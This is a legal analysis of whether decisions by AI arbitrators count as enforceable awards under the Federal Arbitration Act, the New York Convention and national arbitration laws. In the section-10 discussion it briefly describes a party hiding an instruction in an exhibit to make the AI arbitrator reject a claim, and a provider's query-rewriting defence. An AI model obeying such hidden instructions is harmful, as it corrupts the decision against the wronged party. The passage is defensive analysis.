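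The doctrine is a poor fit here. It keeps agencies from finding large new powers in old statutes, and no agency gains power if two companies let a machine decide a $40,000 dispute. Applying it here would also threaten much of existing arbitration law. Since the 1980s, as Horton recounts, the Supreme Court has extended the FAA to state courts and to claims under federal statutes, and has held that it overrides conflicting state laws. The Court did not require Congress to specifically authorise each step. Evans would have to explain why his rule applies to AI arbitrators but not to those earlier expansions.

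### Doctors, accountants and appraisers

Courts have often had to decide whether a private procedure was arbitration, usually because a contract left a decision to an expert without using the word "arbitration".

In *Bakoss v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyds* (2013), a disability insurance policy provided that if the two sides' doctors disagreed, a third doctor would make a final and binding decision. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was arbitration. In *Fit Tech v. Bally Total Fitness* (2004), the First Circuit had reached the same result for a procedure in which accountants were to resolve a disagreement over payments for a business. That court considered how closely the procedure resembled classic arbitration and whether treating it as arbitration would serve Congress's purposes.

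Courts have held that other procedures don't qualify as arbitration under the FAA. In *Salt Lake Tribune v. Management Planning* (2004), the Tenth Circuit held that a newspaper appraisal wasn't arbitration because the appraiser's figure would not necessarily settle the price. In *Advanced Bodycare v. Thione* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce a clause under the FAA because the parties could satisfy it by mediation, which doesn't produce an award.

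The courts also disagree about whose definition of arbitration applies. Horton reports that the First, Second and Tenth Circuits use a national definition, while the Fifth and Ninth have looked to state law. State law can lead to different results. The Ninth Circuit treated an appraisal as arbitration under California law in *Wasyl v. First Boston* (1987), but the Fifth Circuit refused to do so under Texas law in *Hartford Lloyd's v. Teachworth* (1990). Several Ninth Circuit judges have since questioned the state-law approach, and Horton thinks the national definition is prevailing.

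These cases give Marlow some help because they focus on whether an independent third party hears both sides and makes a final decision, which an AI system could arguably do. But the doctor, the accountants and the appraisers were all human, so no judge had to consider whether an arbitrator must be. *Fit Tech* and *Bakoss* also came before *New Prime*. A judge today could follow *Fit Tech* and examine how the AI system works, or follow *New Prime* and consult dictionaries for the meaning of "arbitrator".

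### Coins, oracles and astrologers

Evans frames his question with a coin flip. If two people agree to flip a coin and the loser pays, the dispute ends without a court. In the second part of the article, he groups machines with coins, oracles and astrologers, whose answers can bind the parties by contract without being awards.

A coin flip clearly isn't arbitration, but the lack of a human may not be the reason. If Marlow and Dunning hired a retired judge to flip the coin, she still would not hear evidence or decide anything on the merits, and her announcement of "heads" would look no more like an award.

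The astrologer is a person too, and so was the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. Either could be private, disinterested and chosen by the parties, as the 1910 definition requires. If their rulings aren't awards, the reason must be their method. The position of Saturn, for example, has no bearing on whether Marlow's switchboards were faulty.

An AI system that applies the contract to the facts in the inspection reports uses a much better method than an astrologer does. A program that predicted the winner from the size of the claim alone would be closer to flipping a coin. Evans's examples therefore support a test that some machines could pass. The dictionary definitions he cites remain a separate obstacle, but the oracle example doesn't strengthen them.

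### Whether section 10 fits a machine

Evans treats section 10 as the decisive evidence. He argues that each ground for vacatur presupposes someone capable of moral failure, and a machine can't take a bribe or have a hidden loyalty. Courts would therefore have to confirm its awards with no working safeguard, a problem he calls the "vacatur gap". Broyde and Mei also say that an AI arbitrator is incapable of misconduct, but they conclude that this preserves the integrity of the process.

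Both overstate how much the grounds depend on the arbitrator's state of mind. The first ground applies if someone, often a party, "procured" the award by corruption, fraud or undue means. Dunning might forge an inspection report, or hide an instruction in an exhibit telling the system to reject Marlow's claim. Either would be fraud by Dunning, whether the arbitrator was a human or an AI. Gandall and colleagues expect parties to try hidden instructions and say that Arbitrus rewrites each query to guard against them.

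Courts could also tell whether a machine had exceeded its powers by comparing the award with the agreement. If the clause covers only an office building and the award also settles a dispute over a warehouse, the arbitrator has exceeded its powers. Evans thinks this ground requires an agent who understands the limits and chooses to cross them, but a human who honestly misreads the limits exceeds them too. Section 11, which lets courts correct an evident miscalculation, also requires no bad intent.

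Misconduct is more difficult, because section 10 refers to arbitrators who were "guilty" of it. Suppose the system could read only 300 pages and never reached the delivery records proving that Marlow finished on time. Broyde and Mei cite cases in which courts vacated human arbitrators' awards because the arbitrators had excluded material evidence, and one court treated fundamental fairness as the main test. A judge applying that test could vacate the machine's award, but a judge who read "guilty" as requiring moral blame might refuse.

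"Evident partiality" can describe some biased systems but not others. It depends on where the bias comes from:

- **The provider depends on one party.** In *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), the Ninth Circuit vacated an award because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he part-owned JAMS, which did substantial business with Monster. The court inferred possible bias from money and did not need proof of what the arbitrator was thinking. A judge could reason similarly about an AI provider that relied on Dunning for work. But the statute refers to partiality "in the arbitrators", so Marlow would have to persuade the judge to attribute the provider's interest to its system.
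- **Someone built in the result.** Gandall and colleagues admit that a programmer could make the company always win, though they say this would leave a trail in the code. Some courts vacate an award if a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial to one party. Such a system would meet that test.
- **The system learned a bias from old awards.** It might undervalue subcontractors' claims in general, without any line of code to that effect and without favouring Dunning in particular. Evans is probably right that existing case law wouldn't cover this. But it also wouldn't usually cover a human arbitrator who had spent thirty years among general contractors and shared their outlook.

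The vacatur gap is therefore real but narrower than Evans suggests. Some of the errors he fears would also survive court review if a human arbitrator made them. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

Even if one of the grounds could never apply to a machine, it wouldn't follow that Congress had excluded machines. Evans also needs to claim that Congress would not have required near-automatic confirmation without effective safeguards. That claim is plausible, but it is an argument from purpose, which he rejects when Szalai makes one.

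The gap also underlies part of his constitutional argument. Evans writes that courts tolerate private adjudication partly because judges keep a meaningful power of review. This objection is therefore only as strong as his reading of section 10. He also cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a risk-scoring algorithm in criminal sentencing, provided a judge still made the decision. But Dunning agreed to the machine, whereas the state was sentencing Eric Loomis without his consent. Evans also suggests that due process may require a reasoned decision, but human arbitrators often give no reasons, and courts still confirm their awards.

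### If the FAA does not apply

A court that follows *New Prime* will probably conclude that "arbitrator" in the FAA means a person. The dictionaries consistently define the word that way, and the Supreme Court has already read another phrase in the statute by its 1925 meaning. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* concludes that section 9 can't be used to confirm a machine's decision. But a judge could still decide that "person" only describes the arbitrators of 1925 and isn't a requirement.

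Horton, who expects companies to impose machine arbitration on customers and workers, agrees with Evans about the FAA but not about the consequence. He thinks state law governs what the FAA does not cover, and each state can choose whether to enforce awards made by machines.

Horton admits that this might change little at first. About twenty states have adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act of 2000, which defines an arbitrator as "an individual". Some other states have newer statutes that a court could read more broadly, because by 1990 *Black's Law Dictionary* had replaced "person" with "neutral third party" in its definition of arbitration. Ohio isn't on Horton's list of states with the uniform act, so Marlow would have to argue about the meaning of "arbitration" again under Ohio's own statute.

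### Suing on the contract

If Marlow cannot enforce the machine's decision under either statute, it can still sue Dunning for breach of contract, but it must prove both the promise to accept the decision and the decision itself.

Courts have long enforced promises to accept a third party's decision. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), a contract for hauling army supplies let a quartermaster fix the distances on which payment depended. The Supreme Court held that his figures bound the parties unless there was fraud, or a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith or a failure to exercise honest judgment. This standard doesn't fit a machine neatly, because a judge would have to decide what "honest judgment" means for software.

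Marlow would lose several advantages by having a contract claim instead of an award:

| Stage | With an award under the FAA | With a contract claim only |
|---|---|---|
| Dunning sues before the machine decides | The court must halt the lawsuit if Marlow asks | The FAA gives Marlow no right to a halt |
| The supplier withholds delivery records | The arbitrator can summon the supplier, and a court can enforce the summons | The machine has no summons power under the FAA |
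| Marlow seeks a judgment | A short application, which the court hears as a motion | A full lawsuit, possibly with discovery and a jury |
| Dunning resists | Mainly the grounds in sections 10 and 11 | Any contract defence, such as mistake or unconscionability |
| Dunning's time to object | Three months to seek vacatur | No need to act until Marlow sues |
| Marlow's time to act | One year | The state's limit for contract claims, usually several years |

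If the FAA doesn't cover arbitration by a machine, the most serious loss is the ability to get a court to order a reluctant party to arbitrate. Until the 1920s, American courts generally refused to do this. They might award damages for the broken promise, but these were usually trivial, because nobody could prove what the arbitrator would have decided. Congress passed the FAA largely to make courts enforce agreements to arbitrate. Without it, Dunning could back out as soon as it expected to lose, and Marlow might have no practical way to hold it to the clause.

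Besides the longer deadline, a contract claim has the advantage of allowing broader court review if the parties agree to it. *Hall Street* prevents parties from adding review for legal error to the FAA's procedure, but it doesn't govern an ordinary contract. Marlow and Dunning could agree to accept the machine's figure unless the machine misapplied an express term, such as the $2,000 cap on repairs. A court could then correct a mistake that would have stood in an FAA award.

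If Marlow wins the lawsuit, the sheriff can collect on its judgment in the same way as on one based on an award. But a contested lawsuit could cost a large part of the $34,000. Dunning would know this and might offer $20,000 to settle.

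## Is a machine's decision an award under the New York Convention?

Marlow could at least sue Dunning in Ohio. A contract claim is worth much less if the loser's money is abroad, because no treaty provides for enforcing foreign court judgments as widely as the New York Convention does for awards. Whether a machine's decision is an award therefore matters even more to companies that trade across borders.

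Marlow and Dunning can't test this in an American court, because Section 202 of the FAA excludes disputes entirely between American citizens from the Convention unless they have some reasonable connection with another country. Suppose instead that Serra, a Brazilian exporter, sells coffee to Holm, a Danish roaster, and Holm refuses to pay because it says the beans arrived mouldy. Their contract names an AI system as sole arbitrator. The system reads both companies' documents and orders Holm to pay $2 million, and no human reviews the decision. Holm has bank accounts in several countries, and Serra wants to collect the money from them.

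### The meaning of "arbitral awards"

Holm would have to prove any ground for refusal, but Serra must first produce an award, so a judge's doubts about whether the document is an award would hurt Serra.

Article I comes closest to defining "arbitral awards" in its second paragraph, where the term includes awards made by "arbitrators appointed for each case" and by "permanent arbitral bodies". Serra would point out that neither phrase mentions humans. The first paragraph does refer to "persons, whether physical or legal", but this describes the parties to the dispute. The drafters thus distinguished natural persons from companies when describing the parties, but not when describing arbitrators.

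Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik (2021), in *Use of AI-Based Technologies in International Commercial Arbitration*, suggest that Article I would be no barrier if courts read its second paragraph to include AI arbitrators. They note that UNCITRAL recommended a modern reading of Article II in 2006, when it advised courts to accept arbitration agreements made by email, although the article requires an agreement in writing.

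Neither point does much to support Serra's argument. The drafters mentioned permanent bodies because of standing tribunals such as the foreign trade arbitration commissions of the Soviet bloc, whose members were human. Email changed how parties record their consent, but humans still decided the cases.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) put the question to three specialists. Two of them, Federico Ast, who runs the online dispute platform Kleros, and Radboud University professor Pietro Ortolani, also start from the fact that the Convention does not address it. Ast argues that an award needs only a binding decision from a competent tribunal under a valid agreement. Ortolani observes that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so no principle common to all countries limits the role to natural persons. But he adds that corporate arbitrators are extremely rare and that an AI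 system, unlike a company, has no legal personality.

Lehmann makes the fullest case against Serra in *The New York Convention's Borderline*. He finds some clues in the Convention's text, such as the reference in Article V to the "appointment of the arbitrator", but calls them superficial. His main argument is that states agreed to keep their courts out of a dispute and enforce the result only for procedures in which someone looks for a fair and just decision. Like Evans, he excludes a coin toss, even if a witness writes up the result as an award. He also excludes large language models, because he thinks they only predict what human arbitrators would probably do, based on past cases.

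This argument infers too much from how a model produces text. A system that generates its answer word by word may still compare the inspection certificates with the contract's limit on moisture, and a court could examine whether it did. Lehmann also accepts "baseball" arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's figure in full, even if the arbitrator thinks both figures are unfair.

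Lehmann also gives two different tests. He limits his conclusion to the models that existed when he wrote, which suggests that a better system could pass. But his final definition requires "a human arbitrator voicing his or her own personal opinion", which no improvement in software could satisfy. An objection to the quality of the machine's reasoning needs fresh evidence for each generation of models, but that evidence is irrelevant if the arbitrator must be human, so Lehmann would need a further reason for that rule.

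Sophie Nappert, a London arbitrator and the third participant in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, offers such a reason. She regards the Convention as an instrument of the rule of law and argues that people want others to govern them thoughtfully, not mechanically. She therefore sees a valid argument that an award contains a human element, even if AI enhances it. This objection would hold however much AI improved. It is also hard to apply, because the Convention already covers awards that give no reasons, and a court cannot tell from such an award how thoughtful the arbitrator was.

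The text therefore permits either reading. In *GE Energy v. Outokumpu* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company could invoke an arbitration agreement it had not signed. The Convention does not address this, and the Court held that national law could fill the gap. A judge could treat the question of who may arbitrate in the same way. Article I would then exclude coin tosses and other procedures that don't resemble adjudication, while the parties' agreement and the law of the seat would determine who may decide. This reading is more convincing because Article V(1)(d) already uses those two sources to test the make-up of a tribunal. But it does not help Serra if the law of the seat requires a human.

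### What national laws require

Many arbitration statutes restrict who may be an arbitrator:

| Law | Rule |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1023 | A natural person with legal capacity |
| Scotland, Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010, rule 3 | Only an individual, and the parties cannot agree otherwise |
| Portugal, Voluntary Arbitration Law, Article 9 | A natural person with full legal capacity |
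| Turkey, International Arbitration Act, Article 7 | A natural person |
| France, Code of Civil Procedure, Article 1450 | A natural person, in domestic arbitration only |
| Sweden, Arbitration Act, section 7 | A person with full legal capacity |
| Brazil, Arbitration Act, Article 13 | A person with legal capacity whom the parties trust |
| England, Arbitration Act 1996 | No express rule, but an arbitrator's authority ends on death |
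| UNCITRAL Model Law, which Singapore has adopted | No express rule |

Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik count Sweden and Brazil among the countries that explicitly require arbitrators to be natural persons, but those two statutes less directly require legal capacity. That requirement excludes software, which has no legal capacity, but doesn't so clearly exclude a company that runs the software.

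The French rule, Article 1450, applies only to domestic arbitration. If a contract names a company as arbitrator, the company may organise the arbitration but not decide it. Article 1506 lists the domestic rules that also govern international arbitration, and Article 1450 isn't among them. French law treats an arbitration as international if it involves the interests of international trade, as a sale of Brazilian coffee to a Danish company does. Serra and Holm could therefore choose Paris as their seat without breaking Article 1450, although a French court might still decide that a machine isn't an "arbitrator".

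The Model Law is a template statute that UNCITRAL published in 1985 for countries to adopt, with or without changes. It does not expressly require arbitrators to be natural persons, but it was plainly written with people in mind. Under Article 11, nobody is ineligible "by reason of his nationality" unless the parties agree otherwise, and Article 12 requires a "person" approached as arbitrator to disclose possible conflicts of interest. A court could read these phrases as requiring a human arbitrator or treat them as weak evidence of such a requirement, like the pronoun "he" in the FAA.

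Article 31 of the UNCITRAL Model Law requires an award to be in writing and signed by the arbitrator. Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik would accept as a signature a unique mark that indisputably belongs to the AI system. The draft in UNCITRAL's *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards* (2025) allows an award to take electronic form if the parties agree or neither objects. According to UNCITRAL's announcement, the Commission adopted revisions to the Model Law in July 2026. These changes remove doubts about awards that are not on paper, but leave open whether a machine's mark is the signature of an "arbitrator".

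The award must also state "the reasons upon which it is based", unless the parties agreed to do without them or settled the case. In 2021 Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik considered this a serious obstacle because algorithms usually could not explain their results. Language models now write detailed reasons, but the decision may not really be based on them. Ast thinks only the integrity of the reasoning matters, not who or what produced it. Nappert doubts that a machine "knows" anything, and therefore that it can reason in the legal sense.

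Courts don't ask human arbitrators to prove that their written reasons were their true motives. Lehmann concedes that formal legal arguments often hide a judge's real motives. A court that treats machines the same way would accept a coherent explanation. But Arbitrus's models choose the winner before any reasons exist, so Holm could show that the award was not based on those reasons without having to prove a hidden motive.

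### What Article V lets a court do

If Serra passes the threshold, the court turns to Article V. The list of grounds is closed, so a judge cannot add one for awards by machines. But the English text says that a court "may" refuse enforcement, so a judge who finds a ground proved can still enforce the award, perhaps because the defect was trivial or because Holm knew about it and said nothing. (The equally authentic French text is less permissive for the grounds a party must prove. It reads *ne seront refusées que si*, roughly "will be refused only if".)

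### Inability to present one's case: V(1)(b)

Holm would probably look first for a failure in the hearing. It might show that the system skipped a laboratory report on the mould, or based its decision on a legal theory that neither company had raised. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* links the second complaint to the established rule against surprise decisions. If an AI system introduces an argument or authority that the parties never saw, they have no chance to answer it.

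The ground also covers secret evidence. *Limitation on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Arbitration* (Ohnoutková, 2025) cites a Bremen court that refused enforcement in 1983 because the respondent had not been told of the other side's arguments. Ohnoutková thinks a similar problem could arise if Serra submitted an AI-generated analysis of the beans and Holm could inspect the data but not how the software reached its result.

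Serra's best answer is that the violation didn't change the outcome. As Ohnoutková explains, Holm must show that the outcome would probably have been different without it. Tribunals also only have to discuss the documents that matter to the result. If the system ignored a report that merely repeated another, the award should stand.

Whether a mistake changed the outcome may be easier to test with a machine than with a human arbitrator, because nobody can repeat a person's deliberations without the mistake. If the provider has kept the exact version of the system, an expert could run the case again with the laboratory report included and see whether Holm still loses. One run wouldn't settle the matter, since a model can give different answers to the same question, but a hundred runs would be useful evidence.

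The blog article goes further and argues that opaque AI reasoning can itself breach V(1)(b), because a party can't engage with a process it can't see. That seems too broad, since human tribunals also deliberate in secret and V(1)(b) protects a party's chance to present its case, not its access to the decision-maker's thoughts. Holm would need to identify something it could not answer.

Ohnoutková cites a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case in which 28% of participants said that the risk of due-process challenges was preventing greater use of AI in international arbitration.

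### Composition and procedure: V(1)(d)

Under this ground, a court checks the tribunal and the procedure against the parties' agreement, and turns to the law of the seat only "failing such agreement". This favours Serra because Holm agreed to a machine and got one, so the court has no need to apply the law of the seat. Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik agree that an express choice of an AI arbitrator should defeat this objection.

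The result changes if the contract only specifies "one arbitrator" and the institution appoints an AI system. Bayraktaroğlu-Özçelik and Özçelik think a court could then refuse enforcement, because AI arbitrators are not yet an accepted part of practice and nobody would assume the term included them. But Holm would have to object during the arbitration rather than wait to see who won.

Holm could also rely on specific promises about the procedure. If the parties had agreed that the system would use only the documents on file, and it searched the internet for coffee prices, the procedure would have departed from their agreement. Kluwer Arbitration Blog predicts that such disputes will become more common as tribunals write rules on AI into their procedural orders.

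### Annulment at the seat: V(1)(e)

Suppose Serra and Holm had chosen Amsterdam as their seat. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and Ortolani says a court there could set aside the machine's award or treat it as non-existent.

The parties' express choice of a machine would protect the award less well from annulment than from refusal under V(1)(d). Article 34 of the Model Law closely follows the Convention's grounds but adds an exception that V(1)(d) lacks. A court at the seat may annul an award if the tribunal did not match the parties' agreement, "unless such agreement was in conflict with" a mandatory provision of the law. If the seat has adopted the Model Law and a mandatory rule that arbitrators be natural persons, Holm could therefore win annulment there on a point that it would lose abroad, and then use the annulment to resist enforcement abroad under V(1)(e).

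Serra would first ask whether a court has annulled the award. V(1)(e) applies only once a court has set aside or suspended it. The Model Law normally gives the loser three months to apply for annulment. If Holm misses that deadline, it will have no annulment to rely on under V(1)(e). Serra's position is weaker if the law of the seat treats the machine's decision as non-existent, because Holm would then argue that there was never an award to annul.

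Serra might still collect in some countries after an annulment. In *Putrabali* (2007), France's highest court allowed enforcement of an award that an English court had partly set aside, reasoning that an international award does not belong to any national legal order. In *Commisa v. Pemex* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York enforced an award that had been annulled in Mexico, but only because it found that honouring the annulment would offend basic ideas of justice. An annulment by a Dutch judge applying a clear rule already in force when the parties signed would clearly not meet that test. Singapore's Court of Appeal suggested in *PT First Media v. Astro* (2013) that after an annulment there is generally no award left to enforce.

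### Public policy: V(2)(b)

Public policy is Holm's broadest argument. It depends on the public policy of the country where enforcement is sought, so one country may enforce an award that another refuses.

*Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards*, a 2025 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, groups the objections into three: rules that arbitrators must be natural persons, the need for reasons, and algorithmic bias. It accepts that party autonomy may in principle leave room for new technology, but concludes that current law poses significant obstacles to enforcement.

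On the first objection, Holm would argue that a country that requires human arbitrators has made a fundamental choice. Serra would answer that courts read the public policy ground narrowly and that not every mandatory rule falls under it. A country may require local arbitrators to be human and still enforce foreign awards that satisfied a different law. France's statute supports Serra, because it applies the rule only to domestic cases.

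Bias is a harder problem, because almost every legal system requires an impartial tribunal. Nappert says that a lack of impartiality is not itself a ground for refusing enforcement under the Convention. Other writers fit it under a listed ground. Ohnoutková treats it mainly as a matter of public policy and notes an argument for Article V(1)(d). Holm would need evidence about this particular system, such as tests in which it favoured sellers when the documents were otherwise the same. A general warning that AI can be biased should fail, as would a general warning about human prejudice. Ast proposes running several independent models and requiring them to agree. This could filter out errors peculiar to one model, but not a bias they had all learned from the same kind of data.

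The Kluwer Arbitration Blog article also suggests that public policy includes a right to a decision that reflects genuine deliberation, which a probabilistic output might lack. This is Lehmann's objection, but public policy gives the judge more discretion. A court unwilling to say that the Convention excludes machine decisions everywhere could instead refuse enforcement under its own country's public policy.

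Holm's consent would not fully protect Serra. All three participants in the Kluwer debate think consent can overcome many objections to an award, but not all. Nappert says it can override the grounds in Article V(1) but not public policy. Ast would respect informed consent between sophisticated companies and keep the exception for parties who could not understand what they were accepting. Ortolani adds that parties may be unable to excuse some breaches of mandatory law, possibly including breaches of the EU's AI Act.

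### One award in three courts

Now suppose Serra and Holm chose a seat whose statute expressly lets parties appoint an AI system. Holm applied there to annul the award and lost. Serra now seeks to enforce it in Paris, Singapore and New York, where Holm has accounts. No court appears to have decided such a case, so the following analysis is a forecast.

In Paris, Serra could rely on French rules that are more generous than the Convention, as Article VII of the treaty allows. Under those rules, a court can refuse enforcement for errors about the tribunal's jurisdiction, its constitution, its mandate, the right to answer the other side, or international public policy. Holm would struggle with the first four, since it agreed to the machine, the seat permits it, and the natural-person rule applies only to domestic arbitration. It would instead argue that France's highest court has described an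 award as a decision by arbitrators, and that human judgment is part of public policy. A working group of that court concluded in April 2025 that adjudication must remain human-led, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog article. The group was advising on the court's own use of AI, so its view doesn't bind a judge enforcing a foreign award, but it suggests that Holm would get a sympathetic hearing and that Serra could lose despite having a good case under the French statute.

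A Singapore court would have to address Article I directly, because the local statute gives "arbitral award" the Convention's meaning. Singapore has no rule that arbitrators must be natural persons, and its courts refuse enforcement on public policy grounds only in extreme cases, such as an award that would "shock the conscience". The blog article describes the courts' approach to AI as measured, allowing it to support human expertise but not replace it. Serra should win if the judge accepts that the seat's law determines who may be an arbitrator, and Singapore is probably its best chance of the three.

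Enforcement in New York would be difficult for a different reason. Under section 207 of the FAA, a court "shall confirm" a Convention award unless it finds one of the treaty's grounds for refusal, and the public policy ground is again narrow. But Holm would argue that there is no award to confirm. It could use Evans's argument about the meaning of "arbitrator", citing dictionaries from 1958 instead of 1925. Serra would reply that *New Prime* interpreted an American statute, while judges reading a treaty also consider how the signatory countries understood it, and some of them allow corporate arbitrators. A judge who found the dictionaries decisive would dismiss Serra's application without reaching Article V.

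### The same award with a human signature

Suppose next that a retired judge signs the award as sole arbitrator. All three courts would then receive a document that looks ordinary and, because a natural person signed it, appears to satisfy Article IV of the Convention and Article 31 of the Model Law. Whether the award is safer depends on what the parties agreed in their contract and what the judge did.

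If she read the file, tested the machine's draft and formed her own view, Serra should win in all three cities. Even Lehmann accepts AI drafting on those terms.

If the contract promised the judge's own decision and she signed without reading, Holm has an objection that it lacked before. Ast says that the parties received "a signature, not the human judgment they chose", and he would treat this as a procedural irregularity under V(1)(d). Singapore and New York would apply that ground, while a Paris court would probably ask whether she had followed her mandate. Holm still has to prove what happened, and Ortolani thinks the threshold for refusal is very high. (The Canadian court that annulled an award in 2026 because of an arbitrator's reliance on AI was dealing with a domestic case, so it did not apply the Convention.)

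A third possibility is that the contract required the judge to sign whatever the machine decided. She has then done what the parties wanted, and V(1)(d) helps Holm very little. Ortolani compares the result to a consent award, in which a tribunal records the parties' settlement, except that here the machine supplied the terms. The comparison is imperfect because parties to a settlement know the figure when they accept it, whereas Holm agreed to accept a figure it had not seen.

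Lehmann rejects this arrangement. He argues that the judge merely certifies a result reached by other means, and that if this were enough, people could turn anything into an award. He is right that the signature adds nothing to the decision. In 2021 a Mexican court did enforce an award whose arbitrator had copied the result of an online vote by jurors, but both parties were Mexican. If a court in Paris, Singapore or New York would not accept the machine's decision as an award, it should also reject the signed version once it learns what the contract said.

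In practice, the signature would probably help Serra. A judge who sees an unsigned machine decision must address the Article I question at once. With a signed award, the question arises only if Holm raises it and has the evidence. A party that hides the machine's role may fare better than one that states it openly in the contract.

### Two tracks, and what UNCITRAL has done

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, tries to make that role visible by proposing two tracks. On the first, AI assists human arbitrators, who are fully responsible for the award they sign. On the second, a certified AI system decides the merits. The article recommends the second track only for small pilot schemes covering simple, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, nobody could alter the system during a case,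 and a human would check legality and due process.

Each award would come with a dossier for the enforcing court. It would identify the software and version, and include sealed logs and digital fingerprints of the files to reveal later tampering. The dossier would help most with V(1)(b). Serra could use it to prove that the system had received the laboratory report, and an expert could repeat the decision on the unaltered system. As the article acknowledges, such records cannot guarantee that the decision was correct or the log complete.

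The proposal would not settle the meaning of "award", because even a perfect log would not change the fact that a machine made the decision. The human check might persuade some judges, but not Lehmann, since the human would not form an opinion on who should win. The pilots may also produce few court rulings on the Convention, because the second track best suits low-value claims, which companies rarely pursue through foreign courts.

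None of the three participants in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate wants a new treaty text, though one would settle the point. Ast says that the Convention remained workable through the early digital revolution without amendment. Ortolani doubts that amendment is feasible, because ratification would take years and could leave some states bound by the new version and others only by the old. He thinks a non-binding recommendation on how to read the existing text is more realistic.

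UNCITRAL has discussed AI in arbitration but has not started to write rules on it. UNCITRAL's *Compilation of responses* (2026) shows how far apart governments are:

- Armenia listed AI decision-makers among the topics suitable for UNCITRAL.
- Algeria said that AI must never be an autonomous decision-maker, but also that its use should not be a reason to refuse enforcement. The two positions fit together only if a human makes every award.
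- Belgium wanted UNCITRAL to take up none of the listed AI topics and preferred the Council of Europe, because fundamental rights are at stake.

In February 2026 UNCITRAL (2026) held a colloquium in New York with a panel on arbitrators' use of AI and its effect on enforcement. Leaua (2026), in *UNCITRAL Colloquium on the Use of AI in Dispute Resolution*, proposed a standard of "cognitive independence", under which arbitrators could not delegate their reasoning to AI. She also proposed that only humans make decisions based on fairness instead of law. Jhangiani (2026), another speaker, warned that other bodies were already doing much of this work and that any regulation might be out of date before UNCITRAL finished it.

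At its annual session that summer, the Commission chose the cautious option. *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, reports that the Commission decided to continue studying and monitoring AI in dispute resolution. The working group responsible for arbitration was instead assigned to prepare guidance on remote hearings and remote mediation.

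At the same session, UNCITRAL adopted a recommendation on how to interpret the Convention for awards in electronic form. The December 2025 draft advised courts not to refuse an award solely because it is electronic. Orangi (2026) reports in *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* that several delegations feared loose wording would give courts new excuses to refuse enforcement under Article V. A recommendation on machine arbitrators would be much harder to agree on, since governments would first have to decide whether they want such awards enforced.

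## When a human arbitrator lets AI decide

Unlike parties who name an AI as arbitrator in their contract, parties who name a person may never learn that she asked an AI to decide. If they do find out, they can object that the person they chose did not decide the case, without having to argue about what "award" or "arbitrator" means.

### The rule against delegation

An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. They may have picked her for her knowledge of wiring contracts, her reputation for fairness or her availability, and she can't pass the decision to someone they didn't pick. Lawyers often call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate).

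In large cases, arbitrators often appoint a tribunal secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the file, attends the hearing and may summarise evidence or draft parts of the award. Losing parties sometimes allege that the secretary, rather than the arbitrators, decided the case.

In the English case *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of a tribunal meant to email his secretary for a "reaction" to a letter from one side, but sent the message to a party's lawyers by mistake. The resulting challenge failed. The judge held that an arbitrator may hear a secretary's view if he then makes up his own mind, but the judge thought it best not to ask secretaries about the merits at all.

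In 2014 former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won more than $50 billion from Russia in arbitration. Russia argued that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the awards, citing his time records and a linguist's analysis of the style. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020. It reasoned that even if the assistant had drafted large parts, the arbitrators had not necessarily left the decision to him, and they had taken responsibility for the text.

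An arbitrator may let someone else, such as a tribunal secretary, write a good deal, provided that she decides. The comparison with a secretary only partly helps arbitrators who use AI. Parties usually know who the secretary is and can object. A secretary who finds no precedent for a point will also normally admit it, while a language model may cite one that doesn't exist.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

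In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award of an arbitrator who had let AI decide. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this is the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

Centre de Santé Osman provides housing for adults under contract to the public health service. In August 2019 it signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The first resident didn't arrive until July 2022, and Osman wanted about C$1,225,000 for the period in between. The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November.

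The agreements incorporated a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers. It gave a provider 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. If that did not settle the dispute, ARIHQ could take it to a single arbitrator, whom the two sides would choose from a list of ten. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, about two and a half years late.

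The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 on whether the claim had been brought too late. On 8 August he dismissed it as late, without considering whether the authority owed the money. ARIHQ and Osman applied for annulment on 5 and 6 November, just inside the three-month limit.

They first argued that the award was contrary to public order. Article 2884 of Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the legal time limit for a lawsuit, which is three years for a breach of contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument. Under article 645 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court may not re-examine the merits of an award, and an arbitrator's legal error is not a ground for annulment even if it concerns a mandatory rule. The court looks only at the award's result, and can annul it on this ground only if that result clashes with fundamental principles.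 This result didn't, because the 90 days applied to a notice and not to a lawsuit. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract.

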